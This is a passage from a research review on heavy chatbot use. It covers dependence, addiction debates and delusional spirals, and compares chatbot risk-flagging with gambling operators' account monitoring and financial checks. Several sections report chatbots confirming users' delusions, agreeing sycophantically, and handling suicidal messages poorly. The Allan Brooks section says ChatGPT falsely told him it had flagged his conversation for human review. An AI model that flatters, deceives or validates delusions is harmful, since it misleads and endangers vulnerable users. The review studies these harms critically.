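The survey doesn't show that hours are irrelevant, though. People who use a chatbot more often probably spend more total time on it too. The researchers also counted only large differences that survived a strict correction for multiple comparisons, so they could have missed a moderate difference in session length. And many participants described dependence as frequent, habitual use. If people judge their dependence by how often they open the app, frequency is bound to predict their answer.

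This dependence was also mostly different from the kind people worry about with companion apps. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship-related reasons. The dependent users more often described relying on them for schoolwork, code and decisions, and worried that their own skills were getting worse. Some used chatbots to calm down or sort out their feelings, but in both groups the typical participant strongly disagreed with a statement about being emotionally dependent on them.

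Nguyen and colleagues reached a related conclusion from their donated companion chats. Only 9.8% of the users' messages contained behaviour that suggested reliance, and no single behaviour reliably accompanied harm. Combinations of signs, such as distress, deference to the chatbot and a lack of other support, mattered more, and counting hours of use would not detect any of them.

### Is it an addiction?

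If heavy chatbot use can be an addiction, as gambling can, a minority of users should lose control and suffer far more than everyone else. If it is mostly a habit or a way of coping, problems may increase more gradually with use.

The case for addiction relies heavily on people's own accounts. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Reddit posts to describe three types: escaping into role-play, treating a chatbot as a friend or partner, and asking it endless questions. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the researchers compared 334 posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. Some people could not stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious when they tried to quit, or found that their work, studies or relationships were suffering, and one reported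 chest pain when not chatting.

These posts are good evidence that some people feel unable to stop and suffer as a result. They can't show how common this is or whether it happens mainly to the heaviest users, because people who have no trouble stopping seldom write about it. It is also hard to tell from a post whether the chatbot caused the problem or was an escape from depression that was already disrupting the person's life.

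Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue against the idea of a "ChatGPT addiction". They note that researchers have built at least four questionnaires for it, all based on the criteria for substance use disorders. But someone who thinks about ChatGPT often and uses it more than last year may simply have found it useful at work. They would call heavy use an addiction only with convincing evidence of impaired control and real damage to people's lives, which they find lacking.

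The critical review of 12 studies that Dolan reported on, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026, also found no distinct behavioural addiction. Its conclusion covers only the evidence so far, most of which is too recent to show how people's use develops over years.

Milton and colleagues found that the young adults who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the statements on existing scales, including those for affective dependence and problematic ChatGPT use. The scales may miss a new kind of dependence. Or many people may call themselves "dependent" on a chatbot in the way they are dependent on a car, which would be a reason not to treat everyone who uses the word as harmed.

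The British trial gives some support to both sides. Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less does resemble addiction. But Kirk and colleagues note that a larger dose of an addictive substance usually increases dependence, whereas the warmest chatbot produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. This argument seems weak, because making a chatbot warmer is not the same as increasing the dose. Most people would drink less of a cocktail that was far too sweet, even though alcohol is addictive. A better reason to doubt that chatbots are addictive, at least for ordinary users over one month, is that the trial found no harm to average wellbeing.

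A few people probably have serious trouble controlling their chatbot use, but it is unproven that chatbots cause a distinct disorder. Whether this is called a disorder may not matter much to someone who keeps reinstalling an app that disrupts their sleep. It matters more to researchers counting such people, because if a questionnaire classes enthusiasm as addiction, most of the cases it identifies will be heavy users, whether or not they are harmed.

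### Steady rise, sudden jump or prior vulnerability?

The 28-day trial's results fit a fairly steady rise better than a sudden jump, but only for people who used ChatGPT for less than half an hour a day. The nearest evidence on much heavier use is the survey of ChatGPT voice users, in which the heaviest users were only a little more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend. This doesn't suggest a sharp jump in attachment, but calling a chatbot a friend is not a harm, and people in real trouble may not answer surveys.

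Prior vulnerability probably explains part of the rise. People who feel disconnected go on to use chatbots more, and people with few close contacts are more likely to use them for companionship. In exploratory analyses, Fang and colleagues found that participants more prone to becoming attached to others ended the trial lonelier, while those who trusted the chatbot more ended up more dependent on it. But vulnerability can't fully explain attachment to chatbots, because people randomly assigned to warm chatbots became more attached than similar people assigned to cold ones.

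Milder forms of dependence are too common for the heaviest users to account for most cases. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, 74 of 290 young adults felt dependent. Even if the heaviest tenth of users, 29 people, had all felt dependent, they would have made up only 39% of those cases. In the British trial, no tenth of the participants could have accounted for more than 43% of those who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. The same arithmetic applied to reduced savings among Japanese gamblers.

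Severe dependence could be far more concentrated. The 0.15% of ChatGPT users who show signs of heightened emotional attachment in a given week could all be among the heaviest 1% of users. OpenAI has the usage records and flags needed to check how many are, but does not appear to have published the answer.

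## Are delusions, suicidal crises and impaired judgement found mainly among heavy users?

Nobody appears to have shown that these harms occur mainly among heavy users. Many accounts of delusions involve very heavy use, but most come from people who contacted a support group or volunteered their chats. Researchers have not compared these people with similar users who came to no harm. There is less evidence linking suicidal crises or bad decisions to how much someone uses a chatbot. The person's state of mind and the subject of the conversation seem to matter at least as much.

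### Distress is not the same as harm

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality, for example through delusions) or mania (abnormally high mood and energy). It also estimated that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which was more than a million people at the time. Some people show both kinds of signs, so the two figures can't be added together.

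These percentages include people in distress whether ChatGPT made them worse, helped them or had no effect. Many would have been in distress anyway, since any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal.

Harm also depends on how the chatbot replies. Clinicians compared answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found that OpenAI's updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o. Two chatbots with the same number of users in crisis could therefore harm very different numbers of them.

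Like OpenAI's estimate for emotional attachment, these percentages don't show how many of these people are heavy users. Neither does the share of messages with such signs, which is about 0.01% for psychosis or mania.

### Distorted beliefs and decisions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025, for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Researchers at Anthropic led the team. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a test, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient standard on such a short scale.

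The table gives Anthropic's estimates for the severe level.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

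Mild forms were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

A severe rating means only that a conversation could have distorted someone's beliefs or decisions, so the researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found signs of harm involving beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and involving actions in 0.018%.

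Sharma and colleagues consider these figures minimums, because some people may regret something later without telling Claude, and others may never notice that anything went wrong. Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended, even though some had lost money or damaged relationships because of it.

The potential for distortion varied widely with the subject of the conversation. It was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. At these rates, a programmer who has 100 conversations about code would have no more risky conversations than someone who has 12 or 13 about relationships, but would count as a much heavier user of Claude.

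### From conversations to people

Rates per conversation can't show how many people are affected. At a rate of 0.076%, about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs. Suppose the 1.5 million conversations came from 100,000 people. The 1,140 severe ones could have involved 1,140 different people (1.1% of users) or 57 people with 20 each (0.06%). The first case would mean that ordinary users occasionally have such conversations, and the second that a very small group has them regularly.

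Someone who has ten conversations a week will have 520 in a year. If every conversation carried the same 1 in 1,300 risk of being severe, about a third of such people would have at least one severe conversation within the year. If the risk were limited to a small group, almost nobody outside it would ever have one. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately and did not follow users over time, so their data fit either possibility.

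A random sample of conversations also over-represents heavy users, because someone who has 50 conversations a week is 50 times as likely to supply any given conversation as someone who has one a week. Even if most severe conversations came from heavy users, this might only be because most conversations do.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that some people return to Claude for guidance whenever they face a new decision. They infer this because users who handed decisions to Claude usually did so at a steady rate, instead of delegating more and more important ones. In one group of conversations about romantic messages, users asked what to say next over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. But this evidence comes from within single conversations, so it doesn't show how often the same person started another one the next day or week.

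### Does harm build up over long use?

Heavy use and serious harm could occur together because long use gradually causes the harm, or because an illness causes both. They could also be largely unrelated, if a vulnerable person can be harmed in a single conversation.

Some evidence suggests that delusions build up gradually. In most of the groups of conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined for distorted beliefs, the problem grew worse as the conversation went on. Users asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and users built further beliefs on the answer. In one group, users moved from an initial suspicion to elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution over 30 to 50 or more exchanges.

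Part of the reason may be that chatbots behave worse in long conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, in which their false beliefs grew as they talked to a chatbot. Several behaviours associated with such spirals became more common when the chatbot had a longer history. This effect could be fixable, since OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. The effect also concerns the length of a conversation rather than the total time a person spends, so someone who uses a chatbot all day but starts a new chat for every question may never have a long conversation.

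*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the chats of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, according to themselves or their families. The logs contain 391,562 messages, including the chatbots' replies, and 48% of these are in the two longest logs. Over the days they cover, the eleven logs with dates average between 6 and 208 messages a day, with a median of 57. Most of these people were probably heavy users, but a few were not, at least on average.

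When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation tended to continue for more than twice as long. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to write them. Moore and colleagues also included only logs with evidence of delusions, so their data can show what happens in a delusional spiral but not how often heavy use leads to one.

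The largest collection of cases is in Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues' *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026). The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, gathered the accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Of the 185 usable accounts, 95 came from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians read each account and found descriptions of delusions in 102, and 50 of those described the chatbot confirming the beliefs. Common consequences included isolation (56.8% of accounts), relationship breakdown (33.0%), hospital admission (21.1%) and job loss (16.8%). Nobody verified the accounts, and people chose whether to submit one.

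Intensive use appeared in 42 accounts (22.7%). The share was 14.7% among first-hand accounts and 31.1% among second-hand ones, perhaps because relatives notice all-night sessions or tend to report the worst cases.

The 22.7% figure doesn't show that most of the harm fell on lighter users, because the definition of intensive use was extreme. It required use during most waking hours, or repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or overnight, so someone who used a chatbot for four hours every evening would not count. The figure is also probably too low, because the form for relatives and friends had no question about hours and the clinicians could count intensive use only when somebody mentioned it.

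Even if the figure is right, such use could be very risky. Nobody knows what share of all users meet this definition. If it were 1%, they would be about 29 times as likely as everyone else to appear in the accounts, yet more than three-quarters of the accounts would still be about other people. Similarly, problem gamblers can each suffer far more harm than others without suffering most of the total, because there are so few of them.

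Morrin and colleagues report that people had typically used chatbots for about 12 months, and suggest that risk may emerge over sustained use. This is weak evidence, because only 64 accounts gave a length of use, and many people who came to no harm had also used ChatGPT for a year or more. Someone can also use a chatbot for a year without using it heavily.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), by some of the same researchers, argues more broadly that a minority of users drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. Lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people may come first. The argument relies on published cases and clinicians' experience, where gradual declines may be overrepresented because they give others more to notice. The same people may also appear in more than one study, because many of the 19 people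 whose chats Moore and colleagues analysed came from a support group, and the Human Line Project supplied some of the logs.

### Can a single conversation be enough?

A suicidal person might turn to a chatbot once, get a bad answer and come to serious harm without being a heavy user. The accounts above are poor evidence on this because few concern suicide. Of the 185 accounts, 11 mentioned suicidal thoughts and four, all second-hand, reported a death by suicide.

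Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56% of these cases, and in a few it made matters worse. This failure rate might not apply to new users, because most of the 19 people studied had long histories with their chatbots, which may have made the chatbots behave worse. If it does apply, a chatbot could fail as easily in a person's first conversation as in a later one.

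Bad decisions can also do damage quickly. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which people regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted or helped them word, often to a partner or relative. Some said they regretted it immediately. One such message can end a relationship, even if the sender otherwise seldom uses Claude.

Five of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study each shared only one conversation, which had between 125 and 1,302 messages. Delusions can therefore show up within a single conversation, though even the shortest of these was long. The five may also have had many other conversations that they did not share.

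Vulnerability alone does not make a conversation harmful. In the Anthropic data, about 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Severe potential to distort beliefs was less than a quarter as common, so it must have been absent from more than three-quarters of the conversations that showed severe vulnerability.

Still, moderate or severe potential for distortion was generally more common when users were more vulnerable, more emotionally attached, more dependent or more inclined to treat Claude as an authority, and so were signs that it had led to actual harm. Part of the link may be artificial, because the same Claude model rated both the user's state and the potential for distortion from the same conversation. For example, a user's statement that they trust Claude more than themselves could raise both ratings.

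Harm from a single conversation is hard to study. Someone who made one bad decision after a short chat is unlikely to join a support group for people harmed by AI, and their family may never learn that a chatbot was involved. The small number of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that such harm is rare.

### Does illness come first?

People who are becoming ill may use chatbots more, just as people who feel disconnected do. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026), Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 and analysed 952 responses. They asked about 21 possible early symptoms of psychosis and how distressing these were. By their cut-off, 28% were at elevated risk. These people were screened, not diagnosed, and most will probably never develop a psychotic disorder.

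The table compares the 241 people at elevated risk who had used generative AI with the 605 at low risk who had.

| | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Used chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Had six or more conversations on a day of use | 18.0% | 9.5% |
| Usually spent more than 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Felt that AI was a therapist to them | 46.5% | 22.0% |

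The difference in session length was small enough to be due to chance. This matches what Milton and colleagues found among young adults who felt dependent on chatbots.

Of the 113 people who used chatbots several times a day, 53 (47%) were at elevated risk, compared with 26% of those who used them less often. But those 53 made up only 22% of everyone at elevated risk, so a safeguard aimed at the most frequent users would have missed the other 78%.

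People at elevated risk were also more likely to report delusion-like experiences with AI. For example, 17.0% of them agreed that AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them, compared with 3.1% of people at low risk. But the low-risk group was much larger, so it still accounted for 19 of the 60 people who agreed.

Because the survey took place only once, Buck and Maheux leave open whether early symptoms lead to more chatbot use, chatbot use worsens symptoms, or something else causes both.

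The order of events is clearer in one published case, in which the patient was already ill when his chatbot use became heavy. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages guiding him on a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed medication, but after six weeks he had improved only a little. Meanwhile, his time online had grown from a few hours of games and social media to most evenings spent alone with an AI chatbot. This heavy use can't have caused the original delusion, though it may have helped to sustain it.

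Illness and chatbot use can also make each other worse. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) describes a case in which the clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and worsening mental state, but not as the main cause.

Health records provide more cases but little information about chatbot use. Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients (about 0.07%) whose illness a chatbot seemed to have worsened, most often by strengthening delusions, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. This is probably an undercount, because staff can record only what they hear about. The study included only psychiatric patients, so it can't show whether people without a psychiatric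 illness are safe.

Asking about past diagnoses would miss many of the people affected. Dolan's *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (2026) reports that at one large medical centre, 61% of "AI psychosis" cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. First-episode patients may be especially vulnerable, but they also tend to be young, and young people use chatbots a lot. The figure would be more informative if we also knew what share of all the centre's patients with psychosis were in their first episode.

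The accounts collected by the Human Line Project are similar in this respect. Among the 95 people who wrote about themselves, 54.7% reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but only 8.4% reported a psychotic disorder. Across all 185 accounts, the clinicians suspected a new mental illness in 44.9%, though they often disagreed about this before settling on a rating.

The timing of these cases gives some reason to doubt that illness explains everything. Most of the 86 people with a known date first came to harm between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and ChatGPT gained the ability to remember earlier chats. If illness alone were responsible, changes to the product should make no difference. However, the number of ChatGPT users was also growing, and the support group began collecting accounts in August, when people's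 memories of that spring and summer were fresh.

A limit on hours can prevent a crisis only if the hours help to cause it, but a warning flag can be useful even when heavy use is just a symptom of illness. Limiting the 19-year-old's chatbot use from the start would not have prevented his psychosis, but his sudden increase in use could have warned his doctors that the medication was not working well enough.

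## Can users at risk be recognised early from their behaviour?

Users at risk can be recognised early from their behaviour to some extent. Gambling operators can use account data to identify many of the customers who resemble past self-excluders, and language models can detect most signs of emotional reliance in chats. But serious harm is rare among chatbot users, so even an accurate test would mostly flag people who are in no danger. A flag also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did in the best-documented case of a chatbot reinforcing a user's delusions.

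### How gambling operators flag risk

Online gambling operators record every deposit, bet and withdrawal, so they can look for patterns that often accompany gambling problems, most obviously large or rising deposits. Other patterns suggest a loss of control, such as chasing losses (betting more after losing, to win the money back) or cancelling a withdrawal to gamble with the money instead. A declined deposit may mean that the player has run out of money, and betting at three in the morning may mean lost sleep. All of these signs can have innocent explanations, such as an expired card or a night shift, so operators usually combine many of them into one score.

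To build such a score, researchers take past customers whose outcome they know, such as whether they later excluded themselves or how they answered the PGSI. An algorithm then finds the combinations of signs that best separate customers who had a problem by that measure from those who did not. The operator scores its current customers and acts on those above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold identifies more people in trouble but produces more false alarms.

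In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *3.4.3*, a licence rule on dealing with online customers, requires operators to monitor everyone from the moment they open an account. They must track at least seven kinds of indicator:

- how much the customer spends
- patterns of spending
- time spent gambling
- gambling behaviour
- contact the customer makes with the operator
- use of tools such as deposit limits
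- account details, such as frequent changes of payment method

The operator's response must match the number and strength of the signs. The operator might start with a mild step and go further if that fails, or start with a strong one, up to closing the account. Where signs are strong, it must stop marketing to the customer and use automated processes to act quickly. Customers can contest an automated decision, and according to the law firm Harris Hagan, staff have to review only the decisions that customers contest.

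The rule leaves each operator to decide what counts as a strong sign. *What do they say they are doing?*, an analysis of Swedish operators' plans for protecting customers, found that operators assess risk differently. Most sorted players into three or four risk levels using behavioural data, but some defined risk inconsistently or gave general statements instead of a method. Seventeen listed suicide as an important risk indicator.

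British operators must also check that they interact with at least as many customers as would be problem gamblers at the published rate for their type of gambling. This sets a minimum number of customers to contact, but it doesn't ensure that they are the right ones. Suppose 2.4% of an operator's 100,000 customers are problem gamblers, and it contacts 2,400 people. If a quarter of those people are problem gamblers, the operator has met the minimum but missed 1,800 of its 2,400 problem gamblers.

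### How accurate are the scores?

Deng's 2024 thesis, *Modelling product risk and gambling harms in online gambling*, tested how well payment records could identify self-excluders among the 30,902 customers of British Columbia's online casino. Self-excluders made more deposits and withdrawals and used more payment channels. Deng trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and measured their accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen self-excluder a higher score than a randomly chosen other customer. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Models using payment records alone scored 0.8. Adding a measure of how heavily each person played the more concentrated types of game raised this to 0.87.

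A score of 0.87 could mean, for example, that a test catches 77% of self-excluders and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. In British Columbia, where 2,465 customers had a self-exclusion record, such a test would correctly flag about 1,900 people and wrongly flag about 5,700, so only a quarter of the flags would be right.

The model's results may also overstate how well it would work as an early warning. Customers counted as self-excluders if they had excluded themselves at any time since opening their account, possibly before the year of data began. Some may therefore have already asked for help, which makes them easier to recognise than people who have yet to do so.

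*Online Problem Gambling* describes an older study of bwin customers that compared their early betting with what they did later. Braverman and Shaffer grouped 530 sports bettors by the size and frequency of their bets in the first month, how much these varied and whether they were rising. In the high-risk group, 70% later excluded themselves or closed their accounts. So the first month contains some useful information. But people also close betting accounts because they are bored or prefer another site, and the 70% doesn't show how many troubled bettors were outside the high-risk group.

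### Learning from people who excluded themselves

Many harmed players never exclude themselves, so a model trained on self-exclusion treats them as healthy. Suppose 100 customers have serious gambling problems and 20 of them self-exclude. If the model gives one of the other 80 a high risk score, the training process counts this as a mistake and adjusts the model to avoid it. The model therefore gets better at finding people who ask to be locked out, who may differ from those who deny having a problem or hope to win their money back.

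Many problem gamblers may be missing from self-exclusion registers. *Who chooses to enroll in a new national gambling self-exclusion system?* reports that about 41,000 people, roughly 0.5% of Swedish adults, had joined the national register at the time of the study. Sweden's rate of problem gambling may differ from Britain's, but if it were 1%, the lower of the British estimates, at least half of Sweden's problem gamblers would be missing from the register. If it were 2.4%, about four in five would be missing.

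Some people also exclude themselves without having a gambling problem, as *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* points out. It adds that most models rely on amounts of money and on data from one operator or country, so they may work badly elsewhere. Data from the Norwegian monopoly, for instance, would include no customers who lost more than the monthly cap.

Questionnaires avoid some of these problems. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling with account-based player data* trained models on 945 online casino players' answers to the PGSI, a problem gambling questionnaire. Half of the problem gamblers said that gambling had "almost always" caused them health problems such as stress, while 35% had never borrowed money or sold anything to gamble. A model trained on these answers can learn from people who are still solvent but already harmed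 by gambling.

However, 26% of the 945 were problem gamblers, far more than in the general population. If a test caught 80% of problem gamblers and wrongly flagged 20% of other players, 58% of the players it flagged in this sample would be problem gamblers. If only 5% of an operator's customers were problem gamblers, that share would fall to 17%.

### Checking customers' finances in Britain

Gambling accounts show how much someone has lost but not whether they could afford it. British regulators have therefore introduced one check on customers' finances and decided to add another. Both depend on net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals).

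| | Financial vulnerability check | Financial risk assessment, first stage | Financial risk assessment, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net deposits that trigger it | £150 in 30 days | Over £5,000 in 24 hours | Over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days |
| Trigger for under-25s | The same | Over £2,500 in 24 hours | Over £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |
| Information used | Public records, such as bankruptcies and court judgments over debt | Credit records, such as defaults and arrears | The same |
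| Position in early December 2026 | In force | Approved, no start date | Approved, no start date |

The vulnerability check began in August 2024 with a threshold of £500, which the Gambling Commission lowered to £150 in February 2025. *Financial vulnerability checks* (Webster and Sutcliffe, 2026) reports that operators checked an average of 7% of active accounts in the first three months. Most operators found the results useful, partly because customers seldom volunteer that they have been bankrupt. But the checks use public records, which don't show when someone is only falling behind on a mortgage.

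The risk assessment is meant to find such people. When a customer's net deposits pass the threshold, a credit reference agency tells the operator about any defaults, arrears or debt management plan. Rhodes (2026) explains in *Financial risk assessments pilot* that the assessment does not consider income or cap spending, though people often call it an affordability check. In the pilot, high spenders were two to four times as likely as comparable consumers to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted in the past year. These ratios support looking more closely at high spenders, though they don't show how many assessments would find a problem.

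In *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026), published in July, the Gambling Commission estimates that the final thresholds would affect fewer than 3% of accounts. In the pilot, the agencies could assess 97% of the high spenders without asking them for documents. The industry's main trade body objected that the agencies' results were inconsistent, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Gambling Commission to Introduce Financial Risk Assessments for High-Spending Customers*. Rhodes (2026) replied in *Financial risk assessments update* that operators' current methods are even less consistent. Rhodes added that where agencies differ, they have most likely understated a customer's difficulties or updated their records at different times.

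As Tupikova (2026) reported in *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups*, the Commission said in November that it would confirm the timetable for the first stage of the checks at the end of the year. In the early stages it will not penalise operators that fail to act on an assessment, although its other rules still apply. An operator could therefore learn that a customer is in arrears and face no new penalty for ignoring it.

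### What a chatbot company could look for

A chatbot company can measure how long and how often people use its product, at what hours, and whether their use is rising. These measures are inexpensive to collect and reveal little about what users said, but they are poor at distinguishing people in trouble from people working to a deadline.

In Buck and Maheux's survey, flagging everyone who used chatbots several times a day would have caught only 22% of the people at elevated risk of psychosis and wrongly flagged 9.9% of those at low risk. Rising use may be more informative than long sessions, as it was in Milton and colleagues' survey of dependence. Night use could also be informative, since lost sleep may precede a crisis, but there seems to be no published test of it as a flag for chatbot users.

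The alternative is to use software to analyse the conversations. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes using a second language model to check each message, from either the user or the chatbot, for signs of a one-sided emotional bond. Each check takes the earlier conversation into account and is repeated several times to reduce the effect of a single wrong result.

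Nguyen and colleagues tested how well three openly available language models could find 14 reliance behaviours in donated companion chats. They scored each detector on a combination of precision (the share of its flags that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it catches). For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one version of a detector met their standard. No detector found any examples of the other two, which were compulsively returning to the chatbot and no longer needing to talk to other people. These are perhaps the behaviours most like a gambling problem. But there were only six examples of them in total, so the result is weak evidence of how detectors would do with more data.

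The successes are also less impressive than they look, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, because one in five messages in their test sets showed the behaviour. In the full set of chats, users deferred to the AI's emotional judgement in only 87 of 12,726 messages. A detector with 90% precision and 90% recall in the test would wrongly flag 2.5% of the messages without the behaviour. At the same error rates, it would catch 78 of the 87 in the full set but also flag 316 others, so its precision would fall to about 20%. Precision might be higher in practice, because half of the test messages without the behaviour were deliberately difficult ones that showed a different reliance behaviour.

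Chatbot companies also lack a ready-made measure of harm for training a predictive model. Gambling operators can use self-exclusion, which gives them an imperfect but dated record of a customer saying that they need to stop. Someone who deletes a chatbot app may have been harmed by it or may have switched to a competitor. A company would probably have to ask a sample of users about their wellbeing and match the answers to their usage records, as Phang and colleagues did in their trial.

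### Most flags are false when few people are at risk

How often a flag is right depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people who are really at risk. If a test has recall r, wrongly flags a share f of the people who are not at risk, and the base rate is b, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose a test catches 90% of people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The table applies it to a million users at two base rates. The lower rate, 0.15%, matches OpenAI's weekly estimates for both heightened emotional attachment and explicit signs of suicidal planning.

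| | 0.15% at risk | 10% at risk |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1,500 | 100,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,350 | 90,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,985 | 9,000 |
| All flags | 11,335 | 99,000 |
| Precision | 12% | 91% |

The test is equally good in both columns, but at the lower base rate so many people are not at risk that the 1% of them wrongly flagged far outnumber the real cases. For half of the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 740 of the people not at risk.

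OpenAI describes the same problem in its note on why it accepts some false alarms, comparing the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Fewer than 1% of the people flagged by the test above would have such a disease. The flag from Buck and Maheux's survey, using a chatbot several times a day, would do even worse. It was right far more often in the survey only because elevated risk was so common there. If it worked equally well for a condition affecting 0.15% of users, about one in 300 flagged users would have the condition.

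ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, so the test would flag about 10 million people a week. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the company would need about 21,000 full-time reviewers. The test would probably give false alarms repeatedly for the same people, such as a novelist whose main character has delusions. If the 1% wrongly flagged were instead a different random group each week, 41% of users who were never at risk would be flagged at least once within a year.

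A second test can remove many of the false alarms. If the company applied another test of the same quality to the 11,335 people, and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, 1,215 people at risk and about 100 others would remain, for a precision of 92%. However, the two tests together would miss 285 of the 1,500 people at risk. Errors are also seldom unrelated, and both tests may well misclassify the novelist.

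Flagging would also be more accurate if the people at risk were concentrated among heavy users. If all 1,500 of them were among the heaviest 100,000 users, the company could test only those users, and 58% of the flags would be right. If only half of them were, 40% of the flags would be right, and the company would never test the other 750 people at risk. Financial risk assessments in Britain work in a similar way, using gamblers' spending to select whose credit records to check. Whether this approach would suit chatbots depends on how many of the people at risk are heavy users, which is still unknown.

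### Allan Brooks

In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the conversation lasted 300 hours and that Brooks held these beliefs for around three weeks. That is about 14 hours a day, so counting hours alone would have singled him out.

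The content of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT would also have shown that he was at risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission and analysed them for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He applied some of the classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT, which use a language model to look for specific cues. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

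Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect this, but that the signal was not connected to the rest of its safety process. It is unclear whether OpenAI was running the classifiers on live conversations at the time. Landymore notes in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the company had not said it was using them.

Brooks then reported the problem himself. When he asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI, it replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do. He wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm and offered the transcripts. According to Adler, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and further messages brought more generic advice. British gambling operators must treat customer contact as one indicator of harm. A written report from the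 person affected should be much easier to interpret than a classifier's score, yet Brooks's report led to no useful response. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

This case shows that detection was possible, but not how well the classifiers would work across all users, because Adler already knew that the conversation had gone badly wrong. A fair test would also include ordinary chats from the same weeks, shortly after OpenAI had admitted that an update made ChatGPT too flattering. Many harmless conversations might have contained almost as much agreement.

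These classifiers have an advantage over a score for gamblers because they flagged ChatGPT's messages rather than Brooks's. A company that learns its chatbot has agreed with everything a user said for days can correct the chatbot without deciding whether the user is ill. If the alarm is false, the user only gets a less flattering answer.

### The costs of false alarms and lost privacy

When a flag applies to a person, a precision of 12% means about seven false alarms for every correct flag. Showing all eight people a helpline number may be worthwhile for the sake of one, but suspending their accounts is much harder to justify.

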